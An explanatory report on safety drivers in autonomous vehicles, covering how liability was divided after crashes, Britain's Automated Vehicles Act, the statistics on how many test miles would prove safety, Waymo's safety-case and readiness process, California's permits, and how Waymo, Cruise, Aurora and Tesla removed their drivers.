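Green adds that prosecuting human error does not make the public safer. The operator's conviction may persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it puts little pressure on employers to check that they do. Convicting Uber might have had more influence on how companies run tests. The maximum fine for a felony was $1 million, so the damage to Uber's reputation would probably have mattered more than the money.

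### How other cases divided the blame

| Crash | Person at the wheel | Outcome for that person | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe, Arizona, 2018 | Uber safety driver | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; probation | No charge; settled with the family |
| Gardena, California, 2019 | Driver using Tesla's Autopilot | Pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter; probation | No criminal charge |
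| Key Largo, Florida, 2019 | Driver using Tesla's Autopilot | Settled; jury put 67 percent of the fault on him | 33 percent of the fault; about $243 million in damages |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Nobody | Not applicable | Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report |

The California case is the closest parallel to Vasquez's. Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla on Autopilot when it left a freeway, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit another car, killing two people. He received two years' probation in 2023. Unlike Vasquez, he was a private motorist using a finished product, so he had neither her training nor an employer who was supposed to check on him. Autopilot required constant supervision, so he could not argue that the car had relieved him of the duty to watch the road.

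A civil jury can divide fault by percentage between a driver and a company, as the Florida verdict shows. George McGee had looked down for a dropped phone when his Tesla went through an intersection and killed Naibel Benavides Leon. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found him mostly at fault but held Tesla responsible for a third of the harm and added $200 million in punitive damages. The Arizona prosecution could not divide fault this way because a criminal jury decides only whether each charged defendant is guilty, and Uber was not charged.

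Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had no operator to blame. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to NHTSA. In November 2024, it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a fine under an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years. The charge did not cover the car's driving. By then, federal rules required companies to report such crashes, which gave prosecutors a specific legal duty that they could enforce against the company. Arizona had largely lacked such rules in 2018.

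### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from the person to a company once the government has authorized a vehicle as self-driving. This company, the "authorised self-driving entity", is normally the manufacturer or developer and must answer for how the vehicle drives. The person in the seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and, while the self-driving feature is on, cannot be convicted of an offense such as careless or dangerous driving that arises from how the car drives itself. They still have duties such as insuring the car, and they lose the protection if they don't take over within the time allowed after the car signals them to.

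Under the Act, if a company's car drives badly, regulators can fine the company, order it to correct faults or withdraw its authorization without proving that a manager was criminally negligent. The Act also makes it a crime for companies to withhold safety information from regulators or give them false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or suffers serious injury. For the worst failures, Britain already had an offense of corporate manslaughter. It depends on how senior management as a whole organized the work, so prosecutors don't have to find one guilty executive. The government planned to have the full system for automated vehicles in force in the second half of 2027.

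Safety drivers get none of this protection because the Act counts a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Parliament moved the blame for finished products but left it with the person supervising a prototype, although a prototype's software is more likely to fail.

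## How does a company decide to take the safety driver out?

A company takes the safety driver out when its managers conclude, mostly from simulations and tests, that the car is safe enough to drive alone. It starts with a few cars in a small area and expands if the results match its predictions. No company can wait for test miles to prove the car is safe, because fatal crashes are so rare that this would take hundreds of millions of miles. The decision therefore depends on judgement, and outsiders can see little of the evidence. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora all put people back in their vehicles after taking them out.

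### How many miles would prove it?

Traffic crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organization RAND, calculates how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they are at least that safe.

In the simplest case, nobody dies during the test. If the chance of a death in any one mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F) multiplied by itself n times. A company wants a clean record to be unlikely if its car is really as deadly as the average human-driven vehicle. At 95 percent confidence, such a car should have at most a 5 percent chance of getting through the test without a death, which gives:

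n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a death rate no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles, a company would need to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

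Proving that a car is safer than human drivers can take billions of miles of driving. If the car's true fatality rate were 20 percent below the human rate, a company would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5 percent improvement, it would need 215 billion.

A shorter clean record is weak evidence of safety. Waymo wrote in an application for driverless testing that it had introduced cars without a test driver around Phoenix after 5 million miles on public roads. A car as deadly as the average human-driven one would have a 95 percent chance of covering that distance without a death, and a car ten times as deadly would have a 58 percent chance. Safety drivers were also at the wheel for most of those miles and prevented some crashes that the car would have had alone.

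Injuries are more common than deaths, so companies can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated that a company could detect a 20 percent improvement in reported injuries after 161 million miles. Waymo has since passed 200 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait*. That should be enough to detect such an improvement in injuries, but far too little for deaths. The comparison is rough, because the RAND benchmark covers all American roads and vehicles, and Waymo changed its software many times over those miles. Waymo could collect this evidence only after it had taken the drivers out.

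### Evidence from simulation and tests

Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, explain how Waymo predicts a car's safety without waiting for deaths. Engineers start with hazard analysis, looking for ways the system could cause harm. One technique works backward from an accident to its possible causes, another works forward from a failed part to its effects, and a third looks for accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Uber's braking pause was a hazard of this third kind, because the software held back the brakes as its engineers intended while the safety driver, who was expected to act, had heard no alert.

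The next step is scenario testing. Waymo runs its software through thousands of simulated situations in which the car must brake or swerve immediately, and repeats some of them on a closed course. It takes the scenarios from crash databases, recordings of real driving and its engineers' ideas. It compares the car's performance with a model of a human driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This standard is demanding because many real crashes involve drivers who are drunk or distracted. Webb and colleagues reject comparison with such drivers because almost any working system would beat them. They also reject an ordinary driving test because it covers only basic skills.

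Scenario tests show how the car handles selected emergencies, but not how often it would get into one. Waymo estimates this with what it calls simulated deployments. It can rerun new software on old recordings, which is fast enough to cover millions of miles a day. Or it can test the software on real roads with a safety driver and simulate only what would have happened after each takeover, as Schwall and colleagues did for Phoenix. The second method is slower but more realistic, because the software drove nearly all the way. Waymo uses both methods to predict how many crashes of each severity a driverless fleet would have, and compares the result with human crash rates on similar roads.

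These predictions depend on how simulated people react to the car, and Webb and colleagues acknowledge considerable uncertainty about that. Waymo can more easily check how the simulated car behaves, for example by braking a real one hard on a test track and comparing the results.

The evidence also depends on the safety driver the company wants to remove. Replays leave out the mistakes the driver missed, so poor supervision can make a car look ready for driverless operation when it isn't.

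### Safety cases

A safety case brings this evidence together in one argument. Under UL 4600, a standard from Underwriters Laboratories and the safety company Edge Case Research, the argument covers a given use in a given environment. It starts with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi service is acceptably safe in Phoenix, and divides it into smaller claims that can be tested. One might be that the car stops safely if its main computer fails. The company then has to explain why its evidence for that claim, perhaps a series of track tests with the computer switched off, is enough.

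UL 4600 doesn't prescribe how to design the car or what score it must reach. This suits a technology that companies build in very different ways, but it leaves the developer to choose the claims and judge the evidence. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) acknowledges the common criticism that companies write safety cases after the fact and include only favorable information. To address this, Waymo has safety experts who did not develop or run its tests write the case and a separate reviewer check it, but all of them work for Waymo.

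The main claim in Waymo's safety case is the "absence of unreasonable risk". Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be, and a risk is unreasonable if society would judge it unacceptable. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that United Nations and European Union rules define safety the same way, and that both use human driving as the baseline. The review finds it unclear how developers should deal with concerns that accident statistics don't capture.

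### Who decides at Waymo

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) is the latest detailed account of Waymo's decision process. Waymo reviews each new combination of vehicle, software and service against twelve criteria, in roughly four groups.

| What reviewers examine | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Crashes | Collision avoidance tests; predicted crash rates; the most dangerous scenarios; behavior around pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists |
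| Other driving behavior | Following traffic rules; not blocking traffic or getting stranded |
| Hazards found during development | System safety analysis; cybersecurity; checks that the car meets its requirements; worst plausible outcome of each software bug; management of remaining risks |
| Hazards found in service | Monitoring of the fleet, including suspending service if necessary |

The employee responsible for each method reports its results. A committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and recommends a decision to the Safety Board, which in 2020 consisted of executives from safety, engineering and product. The Board also approves the targets before each review begins, which makes it harder to lower a target after a disappointing result.

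The twelve results are not combined into a single score. Favarò and colleagues write that one missed target seldom decides the outcome, although a single event has sometimes blocked or restricted a deployment. This flexibility lets reviewers act on a worrying finding that a formula would miss. It also lets them explain away a bad result, and the people who make the final decision run a company that wants to launch.

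Waymo has not published its general targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) adds that companies have not agreed on how to build a case for deployment. Without the targets, outsiders can judge whether Waymo's process is sensible but can't tell how close a particular car came to failing it.

The Board can also approve a launch with conditions, such as excluding dense fog, limiting the fleet's total mileage, dividing that mileage between cities, or releasing the software to a few cars first. Waymo then compares the fleet's record with the prediction, and on-call engineers can take all or part of the fleet off the road at any hour. A mileage limit reduces the harm if the prediction is wrong. Even if the cars were twice as deadly as the average human-driven vehicle, 1 million miles of driving would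 be expected to cause about 0.02 deaths.

### From a supervised car to an empty one

Companies usually remove the driver in stages, though the order varies and some skip a stage:

1. A safety driver supervises the car, often with a second operator at first.
2. Employees ride as passengers, so that the company can test pickups and find problems before customers do.
3. The driver leaves the wheel. A monitor may sit in the passenger seat, or a staffed "chase car" may follow.
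4. The car drives with no staff in it, on a few streets and sometimes only at certain hours.
5. The company admits the public and expands the area.

The third stage offers less protection than it appears to. A monitor in the passenger seat can often only stop the car, and the crew of a chase car may be able to do little until after a crash. These arrangements are better for learning how the car drives with no one at the wheel than for correcting its mistakes.

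Waymo starts in a new place with manual driving, then uses automated driving with a safety driver, and finally sends out empty cars. Webb and colleagues call the last step "purposeful gradualism". In early 2020, Waymo gave between 1,000 and 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, and 5 to 10 percent were driverless. By September 2020 it had driven more than 20 million automated miles, 74,000 of them driverless.

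A driverless car also needs replacements for the safety driver's other duties. Waymo's cars have backup brakes and steering, and they have to detect when conditions exceed their limits and find somewhere safe to stop. Staff respond remotely to queries from the car, talk to passengers and help police officers deal with the vehicle. Some of these duties are hard to replace, as Waymo found when floodwater carried away one of its cars in San Antonio.

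The company has to make the decision again after a major change. A car that is ready for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may not be ready for faster roads, and a new vehicle or a large software update can bring new faults.

### California's driverless permits

California's DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment, which allows the public to use the vehicles. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission.

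To test without a driver, a company needs a two-way communication link with the car, and the car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. The company must also notify local authorities in the test area and give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the vehicle. These requirements replace some of what the person at the wheel would do, but the DMV still has to judge from the company's safety case and test record whether the car drives well.

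A permit allows a company to remove the driver but doesn't require it to. The permit for the Uber, Lucid and Nuro robotaxi project came in May 2026, six months before the companies announced driverless tests. Tesla's cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still carried a safety monitor in September 2026 because of California's permit rules, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026). The company was running cars without one in Texas and Florida at the time, so whether a car has a driver can depend as much on the state as on the software.

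California has only recently begun issuing permits to test heavy trucks. Aurora and Kodiak were among the first companies to receive them, Lockridge reported in August (*Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, 2026). Aurora was already running trucks elsewhere with nobody in the front seats.

### How four companies removed their drivers

| Company | First driverless operation | Reversal | Position in late 2026 |
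|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | One public ride in 2015; regular testing from 2017 | Staff returned to the wheel of its most advanced prototypes in late 2018 | Large driverless service; safety drivers for new places and vehicles |
| Cruise | San Francisco, from late 2020 | Driverless permits suspended in October 2023 | Closed; General Motors ended the program in December 2024 |
| Aurora | Texas, spring 2025 | Observer in the driver's seat from May 2025 | Newest trucks run with nobody in front; truck makers have not fully approved this for theirs |
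| Tesla | Austin, January 2026 | None announced | Most cars outside the Bay Area run without monitors |

Waymo moved slowest, launching its fully autonomous service in Phoenix five years after Steve Mahan's ride in Austin. Future Transport News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles* dates the launch to 2020. By September 2026, Waymo had more than 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities, according to NDTV Profit's *Tesla Cybercab* (2026).

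Cruise received California's permit to test without a driver in October 2020 and began carrying the public in driverless cars in early 2022. In August 2023, the state allowed it to charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at all hours. Less than two months later, one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had knocked into its path. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but left its permit for testing with safety drivers in place. Cruise stopped driverless operation nationwide and returned to the road in 2024 with safety drivers, but General Motors closed the program before Cruise removed them again.

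In the Cruise crash, the car stopped after hitting the woman and then tried to pull over with her underneath it. A safety driver would almost certainly have taken over after the collision, so supervised tests would rarely show what the software does after one. Engineers have to think of such situations themselves and test them in simulation or on a closed course.

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after completing its safety case. Its leader, Chris Urmson, had run Google's self-driving project when Google decided against relying on drivers to take over. Within weeks of the launch, the truck maker Paccar asked for an observer in the driver's seat. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that Aurora denied any safety or technical problem. Aurora said the observer only monitored the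 trip and helped if the truck broke down, and could have sat in any seat.

SAE's definition of driverless operation depends on whether anyone in the vehicle is responsible for taking over. An Aurora truck with a person in the driver's seat was still driverless under that definition because the person had no duty to drive, while a Tesla monitor in the passenger seat was expected to stop the car if necessary.

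In July 2026, Aurora introduced trucks from a different manufacturer, International, that run with nobody in the front seats, though roadside assistance staff may ride in the rear on some trips. Aurora completed a new safety case for this combination of truck and hardware, and Edge Case reviewed the company's safety case and found it well structured. Paccar and Volvo had still not fully approved operation without an observer, according to a Morgan Stanley research note quoted in FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*. The bank expected Volvo to begin its own driverless service in early 2027. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reports that Volvo and its partners had launched an autonomous service in Texas by October 2026, but that service may still have had a person in the cab.

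Tesla opened its Austin service in June 2025 with monitors in the cars. Elon Musk announced their removal in January 2026, but the whole fleet took much longer to follow. In August, the creator of the website RobotaxiTracker told The Verge that two weeks of observations suggested the Austin service had become fully driverless, according to IT之家's *数据显示，特斯拉Robotaxi在奥斯汀或已实现完全无监督运行* (2026). *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) also describes this only as possible.

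On September 3, Tesla said it had passed 1 million unsupervised miles, up from 380,000 in late July. Teslarati attributes the jump to Tesla removing monitors from most operations outside the Bay Area. TechRadar wrote at the same time that Tesla's standard robotaxis "often still operate with safety monitors", which could refer partly to the Bay Area, but Tesla has not published a breakdown by city. By November, Tesla had also begun driverless rides in San Antonio.

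Tesla reported "zero notable incidents" in the first 380,000 miles. At the average rate of reported injuries on US roads, human drivers would have a 75 percent chance of covering that distance without a reported injury, so the record doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers. It is also unclear what counts as notable. NDTV Profit mentions a video of an Austin robotaxi pushing through plastic bollards.

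Removing the safety driver is harder to reverse with Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. If a serious fault appears, Tesla can't put a safety driver at the controls the way Waymo did in 2018. Employees began riding in the Cybercab in July 2026, followed by invited guests in September.

### Too early or too late?

Removing the driver too early exposes the public to a car that isn't ready. Waiting too long means more wages, more delay, and continued reliance on a person who may have stopped paying attention. Kalra and Paddock describe two similar statistical errors: concluding that a car is safer than human drivers when it isn't, and failing to recognize when it is.

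A car's good record with a safety driver can make it look ready to drive without one when it isn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car makes a mistake that would cause a crash every 100,000 miles, and its safety driver fails to catch one in ten of these mistakes. The supervised car crashes once per million miles, about half as often as the average American vehicle in RAND's figures for reported crashes. Without the driver, the same car would crash about five times as often as the average.

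A safety driver who misses half of the vehicle's mistakes still halves the number of crashes. Lapses in attention are therefore a reason to monitor drivers better, shorten their shifts or halt the test, rather than to remove the driver.

Safety drivers prevent some crashes, but they can also cause them, as Waymo's sleeping driver did when his foot switched off the automated driving system. In principle, a company should remove the driver once drivers cause more harm than they prevent. At Waymo's 2019 rate, a safety driver prevented one contact every 226,000 miles, but companies have not published how often drivers cause one.

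A less visible risk of having a person at the wheel is that it can make a company overconfident. Uber's test car could not predict jaywalking, but the company put it on public roads and relied on an operator whose recordings nobody reviewed. Uber would probably have hesitated to send the same car out empty.

The strongest argument against waiting is that safer cars would save lives, but it applies much more to expanding a service that has already shown it is safer than to a small first launch. If every vehicle in the United States had a fatality rate 20 percent below the 2013 average, about 6,500 fewer people would die each year. A first driverless fleet is far smaller. A hundred cars driving day and night cover about 22 million miles a year, over which human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.24 deaths. A fleet 20 percent safer would save about one life in 20 years, so delaying its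 launch by a few months would lead to almost no additional deaths.

A small launch also limits the harm if the company is wrong, so gradual removal is a sensible response to the mileage problem. But companies have financial reasons to hurry. Morgan Stanley's analyst called an empty Aurora truck cab "the final significant milestone" in showing that the technology was ready to sell, and said investors kept asking for one. A premature launch also puts pedestrians at risk, and they don't share in the profit. For a first launch, removing the driver too early is therefore worse than removing the driver too late, and a company that is unsure should wait.

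### Responsibility once the seat is empty

When the safety driver leaves, the company takes over responding to the car's mistakes. A passenger in a Level 4 car has no duty to watch the road. If the car runs a red light, police have no driver to cite, though in California they can notify the company. An injured person would normally seek compensation from the companies that built or operate the car, which can no longer blame a safety driver for failing to brake.

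Criminal responsibility does not shift to the company as easily. In Arizona, for example, prosecutors would still face the obstacles that made a case against Uber hard to win. Removing the safety driver can therefore leave nobody criminally responsible for a death like Elaine Herzberg's.

A formal readiness decision leaves a record of who made it and what they knew. At Uber, responsibility for crew size, braking and supervision was spread among several people. At Waymo, a named board approves each launch after reading reports on its known risks. If those reports warned of a serious danger and the board approved the launch anyway, prosecutors would know who had seen the warning. The record would also help the board's defense if it showed that members had weighed the evidence carefully.

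Without a safety driver, remote staff could be blamed for crashes instead. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo's remote assistants can't steer the car and aren't needed for anything urgent or critical to safety. If that is right, an assistant should rarely be responsible for a crash, though Koopman points out that a wrong answer could still contribute to one. Investigators would then have to ask, as they did in Tempe, what the company had trained that person to do and whether anyone checked that they could do it.
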